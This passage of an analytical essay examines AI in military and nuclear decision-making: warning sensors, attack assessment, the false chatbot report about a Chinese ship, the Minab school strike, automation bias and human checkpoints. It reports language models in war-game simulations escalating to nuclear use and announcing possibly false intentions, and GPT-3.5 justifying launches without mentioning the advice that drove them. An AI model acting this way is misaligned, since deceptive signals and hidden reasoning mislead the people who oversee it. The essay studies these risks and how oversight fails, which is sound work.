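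The drone example also came up in the Anthropic dispute. MeriTalk quotes a demand that the military be able to shoot down drone swarms without having to call Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for permission. Michael told the court that Anthropic had proposed such calls in December 2025 for exceptions to its rules. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought operational control beyond its usage terms. A call to a supplier would be useless with only a minute left to act, which is a good objection to requiring a company's permission during an attack, but an officer at the scene can decide much faster.

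Hegseth applies the same reasoning to planning, office work and the adoption of new models when he says "speed wins." Deadlines in those areas usually come from competition, and an extra hour spent on a supply plan seldom lets an attack through. Speed has drawbacks even in combat, where Horowitz and colleagues warn that the need to fight at machine speed could raise the risk of unintended escalation.

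### A resting state and countable units

Most always-on AI doesn't meet the first condition, because its owner loses the work it would have done during a pause. A stored model also goes out of date much faster than a missile in a silo. Hegseth wants the Pentagon to stop relying on models that are "months or years old", so it would probably have replaced an AI system that had been switched off for a year.

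The exceptions are systems that stay idle until needed. Software that steers a drone can be stored with the drone, and an interceptor's guidance computer does nothing until there is something to intercept. These systems could stand down much as a missile does, provided they weren't needed in the meantime, but the sensors that would activate them would have to keep running.

The second condition is harder still to meet. Inspectors can count silos and use instruments to identify what is inside a missile. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty told apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. They argue that no comparable measurement exists that would reveal a dangerous AI system before it did harm, and that methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to convince all experts.

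Even agreeing on what to count is difficult. One trained model can run as many copies, each copy can serve thousands of users, and the same copy can write a memo one minute and help plan an attack the next. Data centres are large enough to find, but counting the computers inside does not reveal what they are being used for. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, so even the company that developed the model could not fully count its military uses. Nor can Anthropic shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

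Removing Claude tested the Pentagon's ability to count AI systems under favourable conditions. It was looking for one company's products on its own networks and those of contractors that depended on its business, but it still had to ask the contractors to search their own systems and report what they found. A foreign government trying to verify a pause would have less access, and the owners of the systems might want to hide them.

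## What AI does to nuclear decision time

The nuclear warning network runs continuously, so AI inside it can't be de-alerted as a missile can. AI could change how long a president has to decide by speeding up or slowing down detection, assessment, briefing and execution.

So far, AI's role is small. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the summary of a workshop with 30 specialists, the United States uses rule-based AI to combine warning data. Much of its nuclear command network is too old to run newer kinds of AI. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that at the Pentagon, nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

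In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, sees no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into nuclear command. He presumably doesn't count the rule-based software as AI. He is more worried about AI in intelligence tools and conventional weapons, because the AI's output may influence a nuclear decision without the decision-makers knowing.

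### Sensor processing

The simplest use of AI is to filter out false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. Other software could detect unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. Similar monitoring of communications equipment might have caught the faulty chip of June 1980.

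The time saved would probably be modest, because no software can make a radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon. The main gain would be fewer false alarms.

Fewer false alarms could also make the remaining ones more dangerous. Suppose sensors record 10,000 suspicious objects a year and the software wrongly reports one in 1,000 as an attack, producing ten false alarms. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 a year, there are about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. Software ten times as accurate would reduce that to 1,000, so each alarm would still be about 99.9 per cent likely to be false. But the crew would see only about one alarm a year, from software that classifies 9,999 in 10,000 objects correctly, and might well believe it.

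The software's accuracy could also fall in a crisis, when a rival moves its forces in ways that never appeared in the training data. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies this difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

### Attack assessment

After sensors detect a launch, officers have to judge whether it is an attack. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. If it worked, officers could spend less time gathering reports and more time considering them. Agahi doubts that AI would understand the political context well enough to recognize a genuine threat. Petrov relied on such context when he dismissed the five-missile alarm in 1983.

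The Soviet Union had already tried to automate part of this judgement with VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials gave it mainly information that fitted their existing fears. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how its biased estimates contributed to a scare in 1983, when Moscow raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during the NATO exercise Able Archer. VRYAN was crude by present standards, but a better program given the same data would also have produced biased estimates.

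Merging infrared and radar data in a single model could weaken the two-sensor rule, because one fault could affect both. Shanahan warns that errors could also spread between connected systems, and the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems. He thinks there may be no time in a crisis to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

### Preparing options

AI might draft strike options to fit the situation, which would address Odom's complaint about pre-planned options. But the specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop put planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses. The software would need large amounts of accurate data about an adversary's forces and intentions, but nobody has data from a nuclear war.

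In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI could amplify ordinary weaknesses in human judgement while people remain formally in charge. AI can deliver warnings, images and reports faster than anyone can absorb them. Even if it correctly detects that missile launchers are moving, a worried official might misread the reason. Slovic and Lin also worry about psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims.

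Their main evidence is a set of survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, published as *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Respondents read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troops killed. Of those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the war, compared with 27.6 per cent of those told it would kill two million.

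Respondents then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent. Slovic and Lin interpret this to mean that the larger strike made the smaller one look acceptable.

The respondents were ordinary citizens who had no AI advising them and faced no incoming missiles, so the experiments don't measure how AI would affect a president's decision. They do suggest that a list of options can change a decision even when every figure on it is correct. People who design software to write such lists would therefore influence the decision, perhaps unintentionally. Slovic and Lin want institutional safeguards to protect leaders from their own worst impulses, because better information alone would not.

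Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, takes a more favourable view. He argues that AI could help people "understand escalation pathways", though he too would leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. His argument is most plausible for work done well before a crisis, when staff have weeks to question a model's reasoning and discard bad ideas. The workshop participants likewise worried less about AI output that people can check without time pressure. A president who had rehearsed several ways a crisis might develop could make better use of the same twelve minutes.

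### Communications

Some automation already exists at the last stage. Horowitz and colleagues mention systems that quickly give missiles new targets, and rockets that transmit launch codes to the silos. AI could also check that a message comes from its claimed sender, or help protect the network against hackers.

Sending orders faster would save little time, since the silo missiles need only two minutes to launch. More reliable communications could matter far more, because a president who trusts that an order will get through after an attack can wait before deciding. They would also help with "decide under attack", in which the president must be able to cancel a delayed strike.

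The same software could do great harm if it rejected a genuine cancellation or accepted a forged order. Shanahan expects adversaries to use AI to fake audio and video of leaders during a crisis. Hacking could also tempt governments to strike first. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider and colleagues in which some groups could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command network. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of those groups launched a nuclear attack.

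### Payne's simulated crises

Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, studied escalation in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also announced an intention, which could be a lie.

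In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning battlefield strikes. The table shows the share of each model's games in which the model reached or exceeded a given level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
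| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice after choosing a lower level, because a rule meant to represent accidents occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, focuses on this rule. Payne's accidents could only escalate the conflict, so the two wars they caused are evidence about the rule as much as about the models.

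GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, usually because they exploited its restraint. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic attack. A model that seems cautious in ordinary tests might give very different advice once defeat looks imminent.

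These deadlines, however, marked the last turn, after which a losing position became final. They did not limit thinking time, so they resemble the fear of losing silo missiles more than a president's twelve minutes to decide. Payne also built each deadline into a particular scenario, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the scenario.

No humans played in the study, so it can't show how real leaders would behave, or whether they would be more careful than the models. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, quotes a New York Post headline calling the models "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts" and accepts it as accurate, but the study made no such comparison. A 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, is better evidence for the headline. They found models significantly more aggressive than national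 security experts in a US–China crisis.

Payne's players also had assigned personalities and a contest to win, and in some games they were told that their opportunity might not come again. A president has advisers, allies and a family who might die. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios are artificial and that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions. He hopes to use simulations to explore thousands of possible crises, much as Peters suggests, but only after researchers have learned where the models' reasoning differs from people's.

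### Perimeter and automated threats

The Soviet Union automated more of the launch process than all but a few advocates now propose for the United States. Once officials switched it on, the Soviet system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could no longer communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to fire.

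Perimeter could in principle have given Soviet leaders more time to decide. Like a survivable force, it gave a leader less reason to launch on warning, because he could expect retaliation even after his death. The system also waited for an explosion before acting. However, it shifted the danger to the bunker, where an official might have had to act on a mistaken reading with no superior to ask.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter as a fundamentally defensive system and contrasts it with one that a country could use for blackmail. A threat to start a nuclear war for the sake of conquest is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Handing the decision to a computer might make the threat more convincing, because fear of death would not stop a computer from launching.

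The study tested this on three British samples. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or aircraft there. They then read that Vladimir Putin had explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO used them there. In some versions, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In others, AI would launch automatically when Russia's warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft.

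- **The public, September 2023 (800 people).** Respondents thought nuclear use about 12 percentage points more likely when the threat was automated. Strong opposition to defying it was 20 per cent, against 10.9 per cent when Putin would decide.
- **The public, February 2024 (about 1,060 people).** The researchers removed a sentence stressing that a computer would have the final say. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.
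- **Members of Parliament, October 2024 (117 people).** They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions. Even so, they were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat.

The 2026 article calls the automated threats more credible. The public found them so, but the MPs, whose opinions would matter more in a real crisis, did not. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a computer, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to one. Participants were also all told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that, and the threat would be weaker without proof.

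Automated blackmail works by removing the time to reconsider, so it is nearly the opposite of de-alerting. Singer thinks no leader would accept it, because politicians, especially autocrats, do not give up the most important decision of their lives. Perimeter is only a partial exception, since it was meant to operate after the leaders had died.

### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement isn't binding, and neither government can inspect the other's software. The statement also covers only the decision, so AI could detect an attack, assess it and draft options for responding without contradicting what the leaders affirmed.

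France and Britain have a broader policy. They promise human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which should include assessment. Shanahan points out that the United States joined them in using that wording in a 2022 paper for the UN, which did not mention AI. The State Department included similar language in the draft of a later declaration on military AI but left it out of the final text.

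The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 1 December 2025) goes further than the Biden–Xi statement. It demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. It expresses concern about "shortened action and response windows" but does not set a minimum decision time or define human control. Like other Assembly resolutions, it is not legally binding.

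The committee approved the nuclear resolution on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States and Russia voted against it. Klare quotes a US objection to a companion resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 166 to 5. US diplomats said the companion resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. Klare regards the US vote on the nuclear resolution as consistent with that view. Washington had voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024, so the change reflects the Trump administration's policy more than any long-standing American position.

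### Why human control does not add time

A promise of human control means a person makes the decision, but the time available depends on the other steps. In the earlier example of an attack by intercontinental missiles, detection, assessment and briefing took 16 minutes and left the president with 12. If AI cut the 16 minutes to ten, the president would have 18. But if officers then needed eight minutes to check the AI's conclusion against the sensor data, the president would have only ten, two fewer than without AI. If they skipped the check, the president would have all 18 minutes, but the AI's conclusion would be untested.

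Faster analysis can also encourage faster decisions. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that AI meant to lengthen the decision window would shorten it by speeding up the conflict. Even instant, perfect AI could add no more than those 16 minutes, while a plan to wait out the attack has no such limit. The workshop found that the US government had no agreed way to compare AI with such changes in doctrine, even though the changes might gain more time at less risk.

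AI used outside the command system could also shorten decision time. Singer expects fast, manoeuvrable glide weapons to cut it to single digits, partly because AI helps them steer around sensors. Rockets still launch these weapons, so infrared satellites should detect the launch as early as before, and the delay would mainly affect radar confirmation. Shanahan describes a more serious possibility, that AI might reliably locate submarines at sea or mobile missile launchers. A president who could no longer count on the country's nuclear forces surviving an attack would have a strong reason to launch on warning, even if humans firmly controlled the decision.

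### Fail-safe reviews

Governments could look for these problems before a crisis by carrying out fail-safe reviews. These are regular, independent examinations of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems, intended to reduce the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that every nuclear-armed country carry out new reviews that take account of AI.

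Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that human judgement was central, and that engineers could test equipment adequately before using it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that these assumptions still hold. It also argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough if that person depends on AI for assessments or to keep up.

Shanahan recommends studying how AI in conventional and intelligence systems could influence nuclear decisions, testing with teams that play the adversary, and disclosing whenever generative AI contributes to nuclear options. Reviewers following these recommendations could, for example, trace a satellite report to the president's briefing and record every model that changed it. They could then insert a false report and time how long officers take to find the error. The measured time would replace the eight minutes assumed above.

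Unlike most physical de-alerting measures, a review needs no treaty or foreign inspectors, so a government can begin on its own, but rivals would gain little reassurance from findings they couldn't see. Suppliers also change models far more often than air forces replace missiles. Each change would make the review out of date, so officials would have to repeat at least part of it beforehand.

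## Human checkpoints in automated decisions

At a human checkpoint, software waits for a person to approve a single decision, whereas a fail-safe review periodically examines a whole system. Checkpoints suit always-on AI better than a shutdown does, because one action waits while the rest of the system keeps working.

### How a checkpoint works

Suppose an insurer's software pays small claims automatically and holds any claim above $10,000 for a clerk. Because only the amount triggers the check, a fraudulent claim for $9,900 is paid without anyone reviewing it. For larger claims, the clerk may see the whole file, including the repair bill, or only a summary by the same software, which would hide any mistake the software made in reading the bill. The clerk may have all day to decide or only 30 seconds. If the clerk never answers, the claim may stay unpaid or be paid automatically.

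Some automated systems need a person's approval before they act, while others act under supervision, where a person can only interrupt. If nobody answers, software that needs approval does nothing, but supervised software continues. Overworked reviewers slow an approval system down, but in a supervised system they miss things. "Decide under attack" works like supervision once the president has given the order, since the strike goes ahead unless he cancels it.

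Real systems don't always stay in one category. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues give the example of an attack drone that can switch between human-authorized and AI-executed modes during a mission. They also point out that software that only advises commanders may shape a lethal decision without carrying it out. A label such as "human-in-the-loop" therefore gives little idea of how much control a person has.

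A checkpoint helps only if checking takes less time than the harm takes to arrive:

time in the queue + time to check + time to stop or act < time until harm

When a person supervises software that acts without waiting for approval, the time until harm starts when the software acts. If the software must wait for approval, its proposed action does no damage in the meantime, and the danger comes from the delay, as it did for the officer approving each shot at a swarm of drones.

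A human check can fail even when the people doing it have enough time. During the 2026 war with Iran, several people failed to catch two American mistakes, although they had far more time than a president would have in a missile attack.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The claim came from a chatbot, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported on CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

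Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarizes the CNN story in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite the answer in the format of an official report.

| Stage | What happened | Known check on the cargo claim |
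|---|---|---|
| Query | The chatbot identified the cargo | None |
| Drafting | AI put the findings into the standard format | None |
| Circulation | The report reached military officials | None |
| Preparation | Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board | None at first |
| Closer look | Officials examined the intelligence behind the report | They found the chatbot's error and stopped the operation |

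The military may have made other checks that CNN's sources did not describe. But any earlier check missed the mistake, and each stage made the claim look more reliable. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the chatbot's answer look like conventional intelligence. To judge how far to trust the report, readers needed to know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and officials seem to have learned this only when they looked into it.

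Accounts differ on who found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst, while Ynet, Schuler and the Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), credit officials. The Jerusalem Post may have confused the person who found the error with the person who made it.

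The story relies on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war". That is possible, but boarding a ship doesn't have to lead to war, and nobody knows how China would have responded.

The officials had much more time than a missile warning allows. Petrov had about ten minutes in 1983, and a president would have at most twelve. Getting aircraft and a boarding party into position presumably took hours, and the operation could have waited longer. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometres in a day, so US forces could have followed it while analysts went back to the original manifest.

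Petrov and the American officers of 1980 had the advantage that they could compare an alarming display with other evidence that did not fit it. The chatbot had already merged its public and classified sources into one answer, so a reader of its report could not see whether the sources agreed.

### The missed note about a school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the dead were children.

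The school had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Los Angeles Times reported this, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes its account. The military reviewed the building several times afterwards, but no one updated the database.

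These reviews failed as checkpoints because the reviewers lacked the one piece of information that mattered, and a target stayed on the list unless somebody removed it. US Senator Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". A rule removing any target whose evidence was more than, say, a year old would have made the reviewers look for new evidence.

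The databases also carried more general notices that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, but senior officers bypassed them, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. Two sources said the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. A separate procedure, target vetting, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but it is optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it.

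How much AI contributed to the strike on an Iranian school is disputed. Anthropic's Claude, running inside the Maven targeting system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to The Decoder. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes officials who told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) also cites sources who blamed people. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that Pentagon investigators had found overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats that finding, but its headline overstates it.

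The later reports are compatible with a human decision. EconoTimes cites Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the school site, and also cites David Petraeus, a retired general, who believes a person made the final choice. Software could have proposed an outdated database entry and an officer could have approved it. The Pentagon's findings might settle the question, but Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reports that in October the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections.

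Better software would have helped only if it had the right information. Some targeting specialists want targets automatically compared with public services such as Google Maps, which could flag a possible school for a person to examine. That seems a good use of AI because it gives the reviewer a reason to doubt a target. But someone still has to act on the flag, and commanders had already bypassed warnings about old data.

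Commanders also had fewer people to help them check targets and draw up lists of places not to strike. Hegseth had cut the teams that do this work by 90 per cent, according to Michigan Public (2026). Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs, so part of the shortage is older than these cuts. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

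Reviewers improve by learning which of their approvals were wrong. The military normally has intelligence analysts study a notable strike in detail, but Cohen found that nobody had ordered such a study for Minab by early July. Central Command, which was running the war, had also restricted access to the investigators' interviews, although commanders still choosing targets could have used them. A US official replied that an independent inquiry was meant to replace the usual study. But an inquiry does little to help the next person approving a target if its findings are withheld for months.

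### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It could turn a checkpoint into a formality even when the reviewer has the right information and plenty of time.

Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make some reviewers more trusting. The participants were members of the public, though, so officers who identify aircraft for a living may behave differently.

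A smaller survey experiment put 113 people in a position more like Petrov's. They worked through five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, with one minute and 45 seconds for each. Everyone saw 25 warning indicators. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a military AI system.

In the last crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended striking first. The results depended on what participants had seen in the four earlier rounds:

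| Group | Share who launched a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in every earlier round | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious mistake earlier | 9.1% |

The percentages correspond to 3, 11 and 4 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human expert, and people might have deferred to an expert just as readily. Still, the third group's result suggests that seeing the system fail once in training can make people check it again.

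The same test on two language models produced a larger effect. Without advice, neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 launched in any of ten runs. With advice from an AI that seemed reliable, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 justified the decision without mentioning the advice. Both models are now very old, and the result may not apply to current ones. It is still a reason to test an AI reviewer with deliberately bad advice before relying on it to check another AI, and to be wary of the reviewer's explanations.

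Organizations can test human reviewers by slipping known errors into their daily work and counting how many they catch. But if they plant too many, reviewers may come to expect tricks and start rejecting good work. Harold Brown had a related worry in 1980, that crews who saw repeated false alarms might ignore a real one.

### The arithmetic of review

The time a reviewer can give each item depends on the number of reviewers, the length of their shifts and the number of items:

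minutes per item = reviewers × minutes per shift ÷ items per day

Ten reviewers each working eight hours a day without breaks have 4,800 minutes between them. That allows 4.8 minutes per item for 1,000 items a day, or about 29 seconds per item for 10,000.

| Items a day | Time per item with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed to give each item five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 minutes | 11 |
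| 10,000 | 29 seconds | 105 |
| 100,000 | 3 seconds | 1,042 |

AI can raise the number of items to review tenfold at little cost, but reviewing each as carefully as before takes ten times as many people. An organization that saves money by automating a task will be reluctant to spend the savings on reviewers.

An average also doesn't show how long items wait in a queue. If 1,000 items arrive within a few minutes and ten people spend 4.8 minutes on each, the last item waits almost eight hours. That delay may be acceptable for an insurance claim, but it is far too long for a warning about a computer attack.

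Checking a sample takes less work but leaves most mistakes in place. Suppose ten of the 10,000 daily items contain a serious error. Ten reviewers who spend 4.8 minutes on each item can examine 1,000 a day, or one in ten. A random sample of that size will include one of these ten items on average, and the other nine will go through unreviewed. The reviewers could concentrate on the riskiest items instead, which works well if the risk is easy to recognize, as with large payments. If they review only the items to which the AI assigns low confidence, they will miss any mistakes it makes with high confidence.

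*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. Former officials told O'Connor that the people behind the AI systems may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, said the systems mainly serve to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

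The daily rate matters most for targets that move or that analysts have just discovered. Minab was a fixed site on a list drawn up before the war, so the military could have checked it at any time in the six years or more after the analyst's note. If a proper check of one fixed target takes two hours, 25 people working eight-hour days could check 1,000 in ten working days. The rush at the start of the war helps explain why commanders bypassed the warnings, but the military could have checked the fixed targets before then.

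### Pentagon policy on human judgment

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. What counts as appropriate can depend on the weapon, the target and the situation.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most new weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, both before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. This exemption makes sense for defending against a drone swarm, but it would be a poor model for attacking fixed sites, because those attacks can wait for a decision.

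The directive governs weapons, so it offers little protection against a false intelligence report. The chatbot in the ship case did not fire a weapon, and people were going to carry out the boarding. The Pentagon also has general principles for AI. Schuler says they require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and make staff responsible for exercising appropriate judgment. But CNN found that military and intelligence organizations use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

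A simple common standard could require every report to name the conclusions that came from AI and link each one to the original evidence. A second analyst would then check those links before anyone acted on the report. This would probably have exposed the mistake about the ship's cargo, but it would sacrifice some of the speed that Hegseth wants. His Barrier Removal Board could waive the standard unless Congress wrote it into law.

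### The "temporal capacity" test

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control of an AI system as the ability of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt an action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". They must also answer for failing to use that ability. They control an irreversible action only if they can intervene before it happens.

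The test consists of three questions. Who inside the organization can stop the system, and who answers for letting it run? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? The third question concerns what Rosenbacke and colleagues call "temporal capacity", meaning enough time to use the powers covered by the first two questions before it is too late. They propose that AI companies publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it.

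The test was designed mainly for companies that develop advanced AI, but Rosenbacke and colleagues think organizations that use AI should answer its questions too. In the ship case, someone with the authority and time to stop the boarding did so. Before Minab, commanders had the authority to remove the school from the list and had years to do it, but the analyst who had noticed the changes apparently had no way to make them look again. Both cases had temporal capacity, so the test rightly covers authority and outside checks as well.

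Rosenbacke and colleagues want each answer to include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. They argue that the most revealing number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. If reviewers approve all 10,000 items they see in a month, either the software is excellent or the reviewers have stopped looking, and planting errors would show which. The count is a useful way to judge a checkpoint, but it can mislead, since a reviewer could raise it by objecting to trivial things.

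Another difficulty is deciding who has to wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues at first ask companies only to publish the answers, not to slow down. That makes their proposal easier to adopt, but a company could publish an alarming pair of figures and carry on as before. They expect contracts and laws to add enforcement later. They also don't set a minimum ratio of checking time to building time. Any minimum would be hard to justify at present because nobody knows how long a thorough check of an advanced model should take.

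### Checkpoints and the five conditions

Pausing most AI means losing much of its value, because it has no resting state. A human checkpoint partly avoids this problem by delaying a particular action instead of the whole system, which works as long as that action can wait. Boarding a ship or bombing a fixed building usually can, while shooting down an incoming drone often can't. Checkpoints therefore belong before actions that are hard to undo and can be postponed with little harm.

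An organization can count its own decisions by recording each one, who approved it and how long that person took. Choosing which decisions to count is harder. In the ship case, a log of military orders would have recorded the boarding as the important decision, but the mistake happened when an analyst accepted an answer about cargo. Another government would not see any of these records.

Checkpoints differ most from physical de-alerting in how quickly they can be reversed. Removing a checkpoint may take only an order or a change to a software setting, whereas a crew has to visit each silo to remove a safety pin. If Blue, in the earlier example of a race, could switch off its checkpoints in a minute and Red needed a week to find out, Red would have no warning. Two rivals could promise each other to keep people in control of their weapons, but neither could rely on the promise in a crisis.

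A government can benefit from human checkpoints even if its rivals don't adopt them. The United States avoided boarding a Chinese ship by mistake because its own officials checked again, regardless of what China's armed forces were doing. A president's guidance to wait before retaliating can also help without rivals doing the same. Both measures are easy to reverse and impossible for other countries to verify.

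Waiting for a human review is easier when other protection is already in place. A warship can follow a suspect vessel while analysts check the report, and automatic defences can protect a base while officers consider a wider response. Without such protection, a commander who believes that every minute is dangerous will be tempted to approve an action before checking the evidence for it.

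## Automatic pauses and emergency shutdown

Unlike a human checkpoint, a circuit breaker stops a whole running system. It trips automatically when a measured quantity crosses a set limit, so it works even if nobody has noticed a problem. An emergency shutdown also stops the whole system, but a person has to order it. Designers of either kind of pause have to decide what triggers it, how long it lasts and how work restarts.

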